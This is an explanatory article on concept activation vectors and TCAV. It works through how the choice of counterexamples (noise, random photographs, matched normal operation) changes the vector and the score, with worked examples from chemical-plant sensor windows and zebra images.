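# Choosing counterexamples for concept activation vectors in time-series and sensor data

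## What a concept activation vector is and where counterexamples enter

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a trained neural network that represents an idea a person can name, such as "striped". Analysts use it to test whether that idea affects the network's output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced the CAV and a procedure for using it, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The usual example tests whether stripes raise the "zebra" score of a network that labels photographs. Earlier explanation methods often mark the pixels that mattered in a single picture, while TCAV produces one number for a named idea and a whole class of pictures. It doesn't require retraining the network.

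The analyst defines a concept by example. A few dozen photographs of striped things can be enough to define "striped". The photographs need not come from the network's training data, and "striped" need not be one of the network's labels. These examples fix one end of the direction, and counterexamples fix the other. Counterexamples are inputs that lack the concept, and together they form the contrast set. Kim and colleagues describe this requirement loosely in the notes to their published code, where an analyst who wants a vector for gender supplies a few female examples along with some of "something not female".

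### Photographs and sensor windows

The same procedure works on machine data. Suppose a network reads measurements from a chemical plant and outputs a score for the class "alarm". An engineer wants to know whether the network responds to a stuck valve or to something else that tends to accompany alarms. The concept is "valve stuck", and its examples are recordings from periods when the valve was stuck.

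Such recordings are time series, which are sequences of measurements in time order, usually at regular intervals. A plant measures many quantities at once, such as flow rates and valve positions, and each quantity is a channel of the series. Because a recording can run for days, the analyst cuts it into windows, fixed-length stretches that the network takes as one input each.

In *CALAD*, Hong and Hur (2026) look for anomalies in data from several sources, including a water treatment plant with 51 channels. Their windows are 200 time steps long, so each window from the plant holds 10,200 numbers. Each window starts one step after the previous one, so the plant's training record of 495,000 steps yields 494,801 windows. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) apply TCAV to vibration signals from rotating machinery.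 Some of their windows last only a sixteenth of a second, with 3,000 readings taken at 48,000 per second.

The analyst has to choose a rule for labeling windows. *Quantum Autoencoder for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) counts a window as anomalous if at least one observation in it is anomalous. Under that rule, a window in which the valve sticks only at the last step is an example of "valve stuck".

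The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, is a standard test bed for the valve and the alarm. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) uses 52 of its variables and lists 21 possible faults, three of which involve sticking valves. *Hidden Markov Model Based Approach for Diagnosing Cause of Alarm Signals* (2021) follows the alarms that come after a valve sticks in the same process. The order and number of alarms varied from run to run, even for the same fault. So a stuck valve has no single signature that an engineer could look up in the network's input, and a set of examples is more useful than a rule in such cases.

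### From two sets of examples to one vector

The analyst first chooses a layer and splits the network there. The part up to and including that layer is a function $f$, which turns an input $x$ into an activation $f(x)$, the list of numbers that the layer produces for that input. The rest of the network is a function $h$, which turns an activation into the score for one class, so the network's zebra score for a photograph $x$ is $h(f(x))$. In the plant, $x$ is a window and $h(f(x))$ is the alarm score.

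Some networks for time series produce an activation at every time step instead of one per window. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (2020) adapts TCAV to this case by marking the stretch of time during which the concept is present. Each time step is labeled 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. If the exact times are unknown, every step of a concept series is labeled 1 and every step of a control series is labeled 0.

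Next come the two sets of inputs. The analyst passes the striped photographs and the counterexamples through $f$ and obtains two clouds of points in the space of activations. A linear classifier then looks for a flat boundary between the clouds, that is, for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$w \cdot f(x) + b > 0$$

for the striped photographs and not for the others. The CAV, written $v$, is the normal to this boundary: the direction at right angles to it, on the side of the concept examples, scaled to length one. Separation is rarely perfect. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put the typical accuracy of these classifiers at 80 to 95%.

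*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) lists several ways to compute the vector, including support vector machines, logistic regression, and the simpler method of subtracting the average activation of the counterexamples from that of the concept examples. All of these methods use both sets of examples, so changing the counterexamples can change the vector's direction even when the concept examples stay the same.

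The classifier's accuracy helps show whether a network encodes a concept. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from whether the network uses the concept for its prediction, which takes a further step to test. That step is pointless if the classifier can't separate the concept examples from the counterexamples. Decker and colleagues trained five network architectures on vibration signals and calculated TCAV scores only for the two in which their concepts were clearly separable. However, high accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how hard the counterexamples are to tell apart from the concept examples.

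### From the vector to a score

Concept sensitivity measures how much the class score rises when an activation moves slightly along the CAV. For one input $x$ it is

$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \varepsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v .$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ lists how fast the score changes with each number in the activation, and its dot product with $v$ gives the rate of change in the concept's direction. The nudge changes the activation at the chosen layer and leaves the photograph itself unchanged.

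Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the gradient of the zebra score for one zebra photograph is (2, −1). The score then rises by 2 for each unit increase in the first number and falls by 1 for each unit increase in the second. If the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small move towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If another contrast set turns the CAV by about 21 degrees, to (0.28, 0.96), the sensitivity becomes 0.56 − 0.96 = −0.4. Stripes now seem to lower the zebra score, even though the network and the photograph haven't changed.

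The TCAV score summarises a whole class. If $X$ is a set of inputs from that class, then

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ in } X \text{ with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of } x \text{ in } X} .$$

If five zebra photographs have sensitivities of 0.4, 1.3, 0.7, −0.2 and 0.05, the score is 0.8 because four of the five are positive. The size of a sensitivity doesn't affect the score, so 1.3 counts no more than 0.05. If a slightly different CAV changed the 0.05 to −0.05, the score would drop to 0.6. A score near 1 means that the concept pushes inputs towards the class, a score near 0 means that it pushes them away, and 0.5 indicates no consistent effect. In the plant, $X$ would hold windows of the class "alarm", and a score of 0.8 would mean that a small shift towards "valve stuck" raises the alarm score in four windows out of five.

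Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for a software library that implements the method, works through the zebra case with a real network, using 120 striped images, several sets of 120 random photographs and 50 pictures of zebras. "Striped" scored 1.0 at all three layers examined against one random set, and 0.98, 1.0 and 0.98 against another. The tutorial also reports the random set's score in each comparison, which is 0.02 where "striped" has 0.98. The two scores add up to one because they come from opposite sides of the same boundary, and the calculation treats the counterexamples as another concept.

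### Repeated runs and the test against 0.5

Any two sets of inputs will yield a vector, even two random sets of photographs. A single score can therefore be due to chance in which inputs were sampled. Wenkmann and Garreau describe an analyst who gets 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next with the same network and the same concept.

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues proposed keeping the concept examples and repeatedly drawing a fresh random set of counterexamples, typically 500 times, fitting a new CAV and computing a new TCAV score each time. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. They halve the significance threshold to correct for testing two hypotheses (a Bonferroni correction). In one layer of an image network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras by accident, and they discarded those CAVs because they failed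 the test.

When a CAV separates one random set from another, its score averages 0.5 over many draws. This is because swapping the two sets reverses the vector and flips the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.1, and the two orderings are equally likely. Individual runs can still score far from 0.5. If only a linear layer follows the chosen layer, the gradient of $h$ is the same for every input, so each run gives a score of exactly 0 or 1, even when the vector is meaningless.

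The number of runs affects what counts as significant. The test statistic for $R$ runs is

$$t = \frac{\text{mean score} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{R}} ,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. With a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2, 500 runs give a $t$ of about 3.4, which is clearly significant. Twenty runs give about 0.7, which is not. An effect that passes with hundreds of runs may thus be tiny, and the average score deserves as much attention as the verdict of the test.

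Some analysts now replace the fixed value of 0.5 with scores from comparing random sets with each other. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) runs each concept 20 times with new random sets, then does another 20 runs comparing one fixed random set with other random sets. It then compares the two groups of scores with a Welch t-test, which allows them to have different variances. The swapping argument no longer holds when one set stays fixed, so the baseline scores need not centre on 0.5. The study therefore reports the concept's average score minus the baseline average.

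Neither version of the test is much of a check on whether the pool of counterexamples was suitable, since every run draws from the same pool. Suppose the valve stuck only in winter and all the counterexamples come from summer. Every one of the 500 contrast sets then differs from the concept examples by season as well as by valve. The scores may agree closely from run to run while the vector points largely towards "winter".

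### Relative CAVs

Kim and colleagues also define the relative CAV, whose counterexamples are examples of other named concepts instead of random ones. With two concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, the classifier separates their activations, and an input's position along the resulting vector indicates which concept it resembles more. With three or more concepts, the counterexamples for each one are the examples of all the others. A relative "striped" vector, for instance, would use both dotted and meshed textures as counterexamples.

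Kim and colleagues introduced relative CAVs because related concepts often produce similar vectors when each is set against random images. "Striped" and "dotted" are both textures, and either vector may partly reflect that shared property. Comparing the concepts directly removes much of what they share, but it also changes what the score measures. A high score for zebras now means that moving away from dots and mesh and towards stripes raises the model's output for zebra. In the plant, an engineer could set "valve stuck" against windows with a failed pump or a faulty sensor. The vector would then help to tell one fault from another, but it might capture little of how a stuck valve differs from normal operation.

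### The half of the definition that users take by default

In practice, users take much more care over the concept examples than the counterexamples. They choose the concept, look for inputs that show it and usually inspect them, but the counterexamples tend to come from whatever data is available. Nicolson and colleagues define a CAV using negative examples that are images drawn at random from the kind of data the network normally receives. Wenkmann and Garreau use random examples because they are "more accessible" than examples of contrary concepts. Schnoor and colleagues describe inputs without the concept as typically easy to obtain, which is certainly true for a record with nearly half a million windows.

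In a network for diagnosing skin lesions, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of negative examples could substantially change what a CAV meant. Decker and colleagues designed counterexamples for their machine signals instead of using a default set. They simulated vibrations with impacts at the frequency typical of a particular bearing fault. For the counterexamples, they simulated similar vibrations with a random impact frequency, intending this to be the only systematic difference.

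An engineer studying a stuck valve seldom has such a clear option. The contrast set could be windows from any time in the plant's history, only from hours of steady production, or only from the minutes before the valve stuck. It could also be random numbers in the shape of a window, which are easy to generate. The software will accept any of these and return a vector labelled "valve stuck".

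## How the counterexamples set the direction of the vector

The effect of changing the counterexamples is easiest to see when the CAV is a difference of means, the concept average minus the counterexample average. Schnoor and colleagues credit this method to Martin and Weller (2019). *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) applies it to networks that predict where species live, subtracting the average for random examples from the average for a concept such as "road". *ConEx* (2026) subtracts the average for other concepts instead, which makes its vectors relative CAVs. Both papers describe the method as more stable than a fitted classifier.

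### What cancels and what stays

Write $\mu_c$ for the average activation of the concept examples and $\mu_n$ for that of the counterexamples. Before scaling to length one, the CAV is

$$v = \mu_c - \mu_n .$$

To see what this vector contains, split the two averages into parts:

$$\mu_c = m + k + u_c , \qquad \mu_n = m + u_n .$$

Here $m$ is whatever the two sets have in common and $k$ is what the concept adds. The terms $u_c$ and $u_n$ cover everything else, such as load, season or a drifting sensor. Subtracting gives

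$$v = k + (u_c - u_n) .$$

Whatever the examples and counterexamples have in common cancels, however large it is. Any other difference between the two sets stays in the vector at full size, and the calculation can't separate it from the concept's contribution, $k$. If the plant ran at high load whenever the valve stuck, and the counterexamples come from all loads, then the vector labelled "valve stuck" also includes "high load".

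This split is only a way of accounting for averages. A network is not a linear function of its input, so a stuck valve may change the activation differently at high load than at low load. The subtraction itself is exact, though, and it gives a simple rule for what happens when an analyst replaces contrast set A with contrast set B:

$$v_B - v_A = \mu_A - \mu_B .$$

The concept examples don't appear on the right-hand side, so however carefully the analyst chose them, the vector moves by the difference between the two counterexample averages.

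Nicolson and colleagues' work on skin lesions shows what happens in a real network when part of the subtraction fails to cancel. They built CAVs for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures", using images labelled "absent" as the counterexamples for both. The concepts have opposed meanings, so their vectors should point away from each other. The cosine between two vectors measures this, and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The "regular" vector had a cosine of 0.11 with the "irregular" one, and zero or less with every other concept. The researchers suspect that the shared counterexamples caused this pattern, which disappeared when they used random images instead. The subtraction supports their explanation, because images labelled "absent" have no vascular structures, so the presence of such structures goes into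 both vectors. "Valve stuck open" and "valve stuck closed" would overlap in the same way if an engineer used normal operation as the counterexamples for both.

The TCAV scores in that study did not differ qualitatively between the two contrast sets, so changing the vector does not necessarily change the score. But Nicolson and colleagues thought neither set of scores was meaningful. With random images, the classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate, and with "absent" images, the vectors didn't seem to represent their concepts.

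### A stuck valve against three contrast sets

An invented example with three numbers per activation shows how much the choice of counterexamples can matter. The first number measures how much the window resembles a real recording rather than static, the second responds to a stuck valve, and the third responds to the plant's load. The windows with a stuck valve have an average activation of (5, 2, 1), which means they look like real recordings and the load is above average.

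Suppose also that only a linear layer follows, so the alarm score has the same gradient, (−1, 1, 0.5), for every window. A stuck valve raises the alarm score, higher load raises it by half as much per unit, and signal-like structure lowers it. The lowering is plausible for a network that gives high alarm scores to anything unlike its training recordings.

| Contrast set | Average activation | CAV before scaling | Cosine with valve axis | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
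|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | (0, 0, 0) | (5, 2, 1) | 0.37 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Pooled normal operation | (5, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 1) | 0.89 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Normal operation at the same load | (5, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With noise as the contrast set, none of the vector's components cancel. The vector points mainly towards "looks like a signal", and its cosine with the valve axis is 2 / √(25 + 4 + 1) ≈ 0.37. The sensitivity along the vector is −1 × 5 + 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = −2.5, so the TCAV score is 0. An engineer would conclude that a stuck valve lowers the network's alarm score, when it actually raises it.

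Pooled normal operation, which mixes windows from all loads, also has a 5 on the first axis, so that part cancels and the sensitivity rises to 2.5. The score rises from 0 to 1, although the network, the concept examples and the alarm windows are unchanged. Some load remains in the vector, and it disappears only when the normal windows come from periods with the same load. Scaling the three vectors to length one changes the sensitivities to about −0.46, 1.12 and 1, but not their signs. The true effect of moving one unit along the valve axis is 1, so the leftover load makes the pooled sensitivity slightly too high.

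The error from load is harmless here only because higher load and a stuck valve both raise the alarm score. If the gradient were (−1, 1, −3), higher load would lower the alarm score. The pooled contrast set would then give 2 − 3 = −1 and a TCAV score of 0, while the load-matched set would still give 2 and a score of 1. Real recordings can mislead as badly as noise if they differ from the concept examples in something the network responds to strongly.

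When only a linear layer follows, each sensitivity is the gradient times the difference of two averages, which equals the difference between two average class scores. Leaving out the constant term, the network gives the stuck-valve windows an average alarm score of −5 + 2 + 0.5 = −2.5. It gives noise 0, pooled normal operation −5, and load-matched normal operation −4.5. The TCAV score is 1 if the concept examples have a higher average alarm score than the counterexamples, and 0 if they have a lower one. Noise reverses the result because its average alarm score is higher than that of the stuck-valve windows.

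The same calculation applies to mixed contrast sets. A set that is half noise and half pooled normal operation has a mean of (2.5, 0, 0), which makes the sensitivity exactly zero. With slightly more noise the TCAV score is 0, and with slightly less it is 1.

### How classifiers weigh the difference

The difference of means depends on nothing but the two averages. A classifier also takes account of how widely the activations scatter around them. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method, shows this in one formula:

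$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_c - \mu_n) .$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each number in the activation varies within the two sets and how much the numbers vary together. If they vary independently, the formula divides each component of the mean difference by the variance of the corresponding number. Numbers with low variance therefore get more weight, because they separate the sets more reliably.

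This can help or harm. The pooled contrast set, for example, has a mean difference of (0, 2, 1). If the valve number has a variance of 0.25 within the sets and the load number has a variance of 4, the weights become (0, 8, 0.25), almost exactly along the valve axis. If the variances are swapped, the weights become (0, 0.5, 4), and the cosine with the valve axis drops from 0.89 for the mean difference to 0.12. Load then separates the two sets better than the valve number does, so the "valve stuck" vector is mostly a load vector.

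Counterexamples affect a classifier's vector through their scatter as well as their average. Windows from one steady regime and windows from several regimes could have the same average activation. They would then give the same difference of means but could give different Fisher vectors.

The estimators in common use differ in how much they respond to scatter:

- Ridge regression fits the labels by least squares and adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. For independently varying numbers, it divides each component by its variance plus $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 100$, the cosine of 0.12 in the last example returns to 0.89, because the penalty swamps both variances. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, a paper that predates α-TCAV, show that for two sets of equal size and a large penalty, ridge regression gives the difference of means apart from its length.
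- A support vector machine places its boundary according to the examples closest to it, the support vectors. Extra counterexamples far behind the boundary shift the average but leave this boundary where it was.
- Logistic regression uses every example, but those near the boundary influence it most.

*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) explains when these methods agree. Its own method subtracts the average of all the examples from the concept average. This gives a vector in the same direction as the difference of means, and half as long when the two sets are equal in size. The direction also matches Fisher's discriminant if both sets follow Gaussian distributions with equal scatter in every direction. An older result connects this to support vector machines by showing that their solution is Fisher's discriminant computed on the support vectors alone. In layers with far more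 activation values than there are examples, most examples tend to be support vectors, which brings the methods closer together.

Schmalwasser and colleagues acknowledge that equal scatter is a strong assumption. In their tests on image networks, however, the simple method gave vectors similar to those from support vector machines and was 46 times faster on average. It was also more accurate than the full Fisher discriminant for various architectures. The full discriminant relies on an estimate of how a layer's values vary together. One layer they mention has 100,352 values per image, and the 60 concept images and 60 random images they used are too few for a reliable estimate.

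### When the weights point away from the concept

A classifier's vector can point in a different direction from the concept even if the average activations of the concept examples and counterexamples differ only in the concept. This happens when the activations contain a distractor, a source of variation unrelated to the concept that affects several activation values at once.

Suppose the first of two numbers responds to the stuck valve but also fluctuates with load, and the second responds only to load. The load is the same on average in both sets, so the difference of means is (1, 0), which is the direction of the concept. A classifier can separate the sets better by subtracting the second number from the first, which removes the load fluctuation. Its weights are then (1, −1), 45 degrees away from the concept. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) finds that in linear models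 the distractor, here the load fluctuation, largely determines the direction of the weights, because the best weights are at right angles to it.

The distinction comes from brain research. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues separated a "filter", the weights that best extract a signal, from a "pattern", the way the signal appears in the measurements. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* deals with the same problem in magnetic recordings of brain activity, where its decoders can put weight on sources with no relevant signal because this cancels correlated noise. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data corrects the problem. For Fisher's discriminant, this undoes the division by scatter and restores the direction of the difference of means.

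Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the idea to CAVs. An ordinary classifier predicts the concept label from the activation, whereas their pattern-based CAV uses regression to predict each number in the activation from the label. When the label only marks the concept as present or absent, the result is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept.

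They also calculate how far a classifier's vector turns. Let the true concept direction be (1, 0), and add a distractor of variance 1 at 45 degrees to it, plus background noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The least noisy weights are

$$w = \left(1, \; -\frac{0.5}{\sigma^2 + 0.5}\right) .$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the second weight is −0.83, and the vector lies about 40 degrees from the concept. Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression tends to produce this tilt, as does a support vector machine given enough examples. The tilt can reverse a TCAV score. For example, if the gradient of the alarm score is (1, 1.5), a stuck valve and high load both raise the score, but the sensitivity along the tilted vector is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25.

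Scale causes a similar problem. If one number in the activation is multiplied by ten, the corresponding part of the mean difference grows tenfold, as does the actual change that the concept causes. The corresponding weight in an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks to a tenth, because the smaller weight now contributes the same amount to the prediction.

To test this in real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images with and without a concept, such as a timestamp pasted onto a photograph of a skin lesion, and treated the difference between the two activations as the true concept direction. In one standard image network, pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than those from a support vector machine at all 13 convolutional layers and in all three datasets. The support vector machine was better at separating the two sets, as expected. This comparison somewhat favours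 the pattern-based method, since the "true" direction is itself a difference of activations.

Their experiment with synthetic birds is a more independent check. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and the other parts were random. A network could classify the birds only by using the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. In two of the three networks in the main comparison, pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while classifier-based CAVs fell short. In the third, all the methods reached the maximum distance. Most of the CAV classifiers were over 90% accurate on unseen images, so the error could not be detected from their accuracy.

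Pahde and colleagues recommend ordinary classifiers over pattern-based CAVs for deciding whether a concept is present in an input, where the only aim is to separate inputs with the concept from those without it. When they used CAVs to train networks to stop relying on irrelevant features, pattern-based CAVs generally did best in convolutional networks but had no clear lead in a vision transformer, a different type of image network.

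The proof that noise drops out of a pattern-based CAV assumes that the noise is independent of the concept label, and this is the important condition for choosing counterexamples. Load that fluctuates equally in both sets meets the condition, but load that is higher when the valve sticks does not, so it stays in the vector. Every vector in the three-axis table is a pattern-based CAV, including the one that gives the wrong answer. The method corrects for correlations within the two sets but not for differences between their averages.

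### Predicting the vector from the two sets

Schnoor and colleagues treat the CAV as a random vector, since it depends on which examples the analyst happens to draw. For the difference of means, with $n_c$ concept examples and $n_n$ counterexamples, they derive

$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \mu_c - \mu_n , \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_c}{n_c} + \frac{\Sigma_n}{n_n} ,$$

where the averages and covariances now describe the whole populations from which the examples come. More examples reduce the scatter of the vector but don't change its expected direction.

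The same quantities predict how accurate a CAV will be as a classifier. The dot product of an activation with the vector gives one number per input. If these numbers follow a bell curve for each set, the overlap of the two curves gives the error rate. In the valve example, if the activations have variance 1 in every direction and the two sets are equal in size, the CAV would separate stuck-valve windows from noise with 99.7% accuracy, from pooled normal operation with 87%, and from load-matched normal operation with 84%. Accuracy is highest for the vector with the wrong sign and lowest for the one that lies exactly on the valve axis.

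Schnoor and colleagues checked their predictions on two networks. The first was ResNet-18, a common image network, applied to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with "blue" as the concept. The second was a small network with three hidden layers that they trained on synthetic time series, with "high frequency" as the concept. Each series was a sine wave plus a linear trend and noise, and the classes depended on whether amplitude, frequency and trend were high or low.

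In both cases, the counterexamples were pure noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The predicted error rates and distributions closely matched the measured ones. This is good evidence for the formulas, but it doesn't support using noise as counterexamples, because the experiments didn't compare noise with any alternative or test what the vectors meant. A low-frequency sine wave with the same amplitude and trend would differ from the concept examples only in frequency. Noise also differs in containing no sine wave, and the subtraction above puts that difference into the "high frequency" vector.

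### An attack on the score

The paper also describes an attack that pushes TCAV scores up or down. The attacker picks a desired sign of sensitivity for each class, and an optimiser adjusts the vector to reduce the number of inputs with the opposite sign. Schnoor and colleagues tested the attack on three classes at one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, and two choices of signs produced visibly different distributions of sensitivities. They present this as a worst case and as a reason to study the choice of counterexamples, which they call "rather arbitrary", more systematically.

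The result is convincing as a worst case but not surprising, because a layer often has thousands of numbers and the test may use only a few hundred inputs. If the gradients for those inputs are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others), an attacker can find a vector that produces whichever pattern of signs they want. Someone who can choose the vector freely can therefore control the TCAV score.

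The attack is much weaker evidence about ordinary use, because it changes the vector directly without constructing a set of counterexamples. To produce a vector $v$ by the difference of means, an attacker would need counterexamples whose average activation is $\mu_c - t v$ for some positive number $t$. Schnoor and colleagues don't show that any real inputs have such an average, and they don't estimate how often a reasonable choice of counterexamples reverses a score.

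When only a linear layer follows, however, an engineer can choose the result without an optimiser, because the TCAV score depends on whether the concept examples or the counterexamples have the higher average class score. Counterexamples from the plant's quietest hours would give "valve stuck" a score of 1, while counterexamples from hours when other faults set off stronger alarms would give it a score of 0. Both sets of counterexamples would consist entirely of real windows in which the valve worked properly.

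## What random counterexamples are for images, and whether noise will do

Some accounts of TCAV recommend, or at least accept, noise as a contrast set for images. *TCAV 101*, a blog post about implementing the method, calls random noise "an effective counterexample" for images because it "contains no meaningful patterns", but advises a more careful choice for time series. Its only experiment uses sensor data from a water-treatment plant, so it doesn't test the claim about images.

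### Random photographs and random pixels

Kim and colleagues give "a set of random photos" as their example of a negative set, and their original method doesn't use noise for this purpose. "Random" describes how the analyst picks the photographs, each of which is an ordinary picture of something like a dog or a street. In a noise image, a computer draws every pixel independently, so the result looks like static on an untuned television.

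Later work mostly follows the original. Captum's tutorial samples its random sets uniformly from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and keeps them separate from the concept and zebra images. Wenkmann and Garreau sample uniformly from the network's training set, and *ConEx* builds its relative CAVs from parts of images.

The word "noise" could easily lead a reader to conclude that static is the standard choice, though, because some researchers use it for random photographs. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) tests a variant of the method by mixing random photographs, which it calls "noise", into the concept examples. Martin (2019) does the same in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a Cambridge master's dissertation. A few researchers do mean static. Schnoor and colleagues allow the non-concept examples to be either arbitrary inputs without the concept "or noise", and they used noise as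 the counterexamples for "blue" in the experiment described earlier.

### Why a broad pool of photographs works

Photographs of striped things share edges, shading, smooth surfaces and lens blur with other photographs. These features cancel out when the contrast set consists of photographs, leaving the stripes and anything else that is more common in one set than in the other.

If the vector is a difference of means, and grass appears in a share $p_c$ of the concept images and a share $p_n$ of the counterexamples, the remainder is roughly $p_c - p_n$ times the effect of grass. With grass in none of the striped images and 10% of a random pool, the remainder is −0.1 times that effect. With a pool of football pictures, it would be nearly −1 times that effect, and the "striped" vector would partly represent "not grass". A broad pool works because it has thousands of themes, each appearing in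 a small share of the images.

Nobody needs to check the random photographs for stripes. By the same estimate, if 2% of them contain stripes, the stripe part of the vector shrinks by 2%, and the vector's direction hardly changes.

Random photographs vary so much that a set of 50 gives only a rough estimate of the pool's average. In one layer of an image network, Martin measured how far activations lay from the average of their own set. The mean distance was 75 for striped images, 99 for grassland and 108 for random photographs. If a theme makes up 10% of the pool, its share of a random set of 50 will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, and many themes will be off at once.

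Martin kept the same 50 striped images and varied the set of 50 random ImageNet photographs. In a late layer, the zebra scores averaged 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.28, so the choice of random photographs could lead to almost any conclusion. Computing the CAV from the difference of means reduced the standard deviation to 0.085, and enlarging each random set to 500 photographs reduced it to 0.042. *Adversarial TCAV* (2020) reports similar variation in a "fins" CAV used to sort pictures of sharks, with recall ranging from 19% to 78% depending on the random seed.

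More photographs are at least easy to collect. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled concepts, has about 50 examples, while an analyst can draw random images freely from ImageNet.

Concept images can differ from random photographs in more than the concept. Many of the striped images in Martin's study were close-ups of a texture filling the whole frame, whereas most ordinary photographs show objects against a background. The classifier put only 44 of 150 zebra photographs on the "striped" side of its boundary. One of the photographs on the other side had clear stripes, but only in the middle, and Martin suspected that the classifier had learned "stripes across the entire image". After Martin added that single photograph to the concept examples and refitted the classifier, it put 136 of the 150 on the striped side, and the TCAV score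 rose from 0.54 to 0.61. Using other textures as counterexamples, as in a relative CAV, would have removed this difference.

### What noise leaves in the vector

Static has no edges, surfaces or shading, so using it as the counterexample doesn't cancel these features out of the vector. The vector labelled "striped" therefore also encodes the difference between photographs and static, which is probably the larger part of it in most layers.

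A small invented example shows the consequences. Suppose a layer has one number for photographic structure, one for stripes and one for dots. Striped images average (5, 2, 0), dotted images (5, 0, 2), random photographs (5, 0, 0) and noise (0, 0, 0). The zebra score has the gradient (0.5, 1, −0.5) everywhere, so stripes raise it and dots lower it. The sensitivities along the unscaled difference of means are:

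| Concept examples | Against noise | Against random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Striped images | 4.5 | 2 |
| Dotted images | 1.5 | −1 |
| Random photographs | 2.5 | 0 on average |

With random photographs as counterexamples, "striped" correctly gets a TCAV score of 1 and "dotted" gets 0. When noise replaces the photographs, both get 1, and so does a meaningless "concept" made of random photographs. The two texture vectors also have a cosine similarity of 25/29, or about 0.86, although stripes and dots have separate axes in this layer.

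The usual checks, classifier accuracy and a significance test over repeated runs, would not reveal the error. Static is so easy to separate from photographs that the classifier will be accurate even if the network has no representation of stripes. The repeated runs all use the same kind of static, so "dotted" would pass the significance test.

Wenkmann and Garreau assume in their proof that the random examples surround the average of the concept examples, meaning that in every direction from that average, some fixed share of the random examples lies further out. They find that this generally holds in practice for examples drawn from the training data. It fails if noise images form a tight cluster away from the photographs. The classifier can then separate the two sets by placing a boundary between the cluster and the photographs, without taking account of stripes.

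Noise can also push a trained network toward particular classes. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) describes feeding a million noise images to networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One large network assigned none of the images to about half of the classes. The images were small and built from wavelets instead of independent pixels, so the result only suggests how networks would treat static. Kim and colleagues found that a slight, deliberate change to what was essentially a noise image made a network label it "zebra" with 100% confidence.

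A network's responses to static can decide the TCAV score. When only a linear layer follows the layer being tested, static that happens to score high for a class makes almost every concept seem to count against that class. Static that scores low has the opposite effect. Training on photographs doesn't teach a network to respond to static in any particular way.

Leaving out the counterexamples doesn't avoid the problem. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, describes work that averages the activations of the concept examples, so that the choice of random negatives can't affect the result. This is the same as taking a difference of means with counterexamples whose activations average zero in every dimension, the case shown in the noise column of the table above.

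### Where noise does little harm

Noise and photographs can be almost interchangeable as counterexamples at the first step of an image network. Captum's tutorial rescales the pixels so that ImageNet photographs have an average of about 0 and a variance of about 1 in each colour channel, and the noise that Schnoor and colleagues used has the same average and variance. The first step of a convolutional network is a linear filter, whose average output depends only on its average input. A concept vector computed there as a difference of means would therefore be nearly the same with either set of counterexamples, apart from the effect of regularities such as bright skies at the top of photographs.

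This equivalence ends at the next step, which in most such networks replaces negative values with zero. For example, a filter might average a patch of 7 by 7 pixels. In a smooth part of a photograph, all 49 pixels have about the same value, so the output varies as much as a single pixel, with a standard deviation of 1. In noise, the 49 values largely cancel, and the standard deviation is only 1/7. If the outputs follow bell curves, their averages after negative values become zero are about 0.40 for the photographs and 0.06 for the noise. A filter for fine speckle would have a higher average for the noise. Later layers therefore receive inputs that already differ on average between photographs and noise.

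Noise is a fairly safe counterexample for colours. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects became accurate only in higher layers. A "blue" vector computed against noise still contains "smooth rather than speckled", but this doesn't affect the result if the class score doesn't depend on speckle. For textures, noise has one advantage over photographs. It fills the frame and shows no object, just like a close-up of stripes, so the difference that caused problems for Martin's classifier would largely disappear. Experiments would have to show whether this outweighs the lack of edges and smooth areas.

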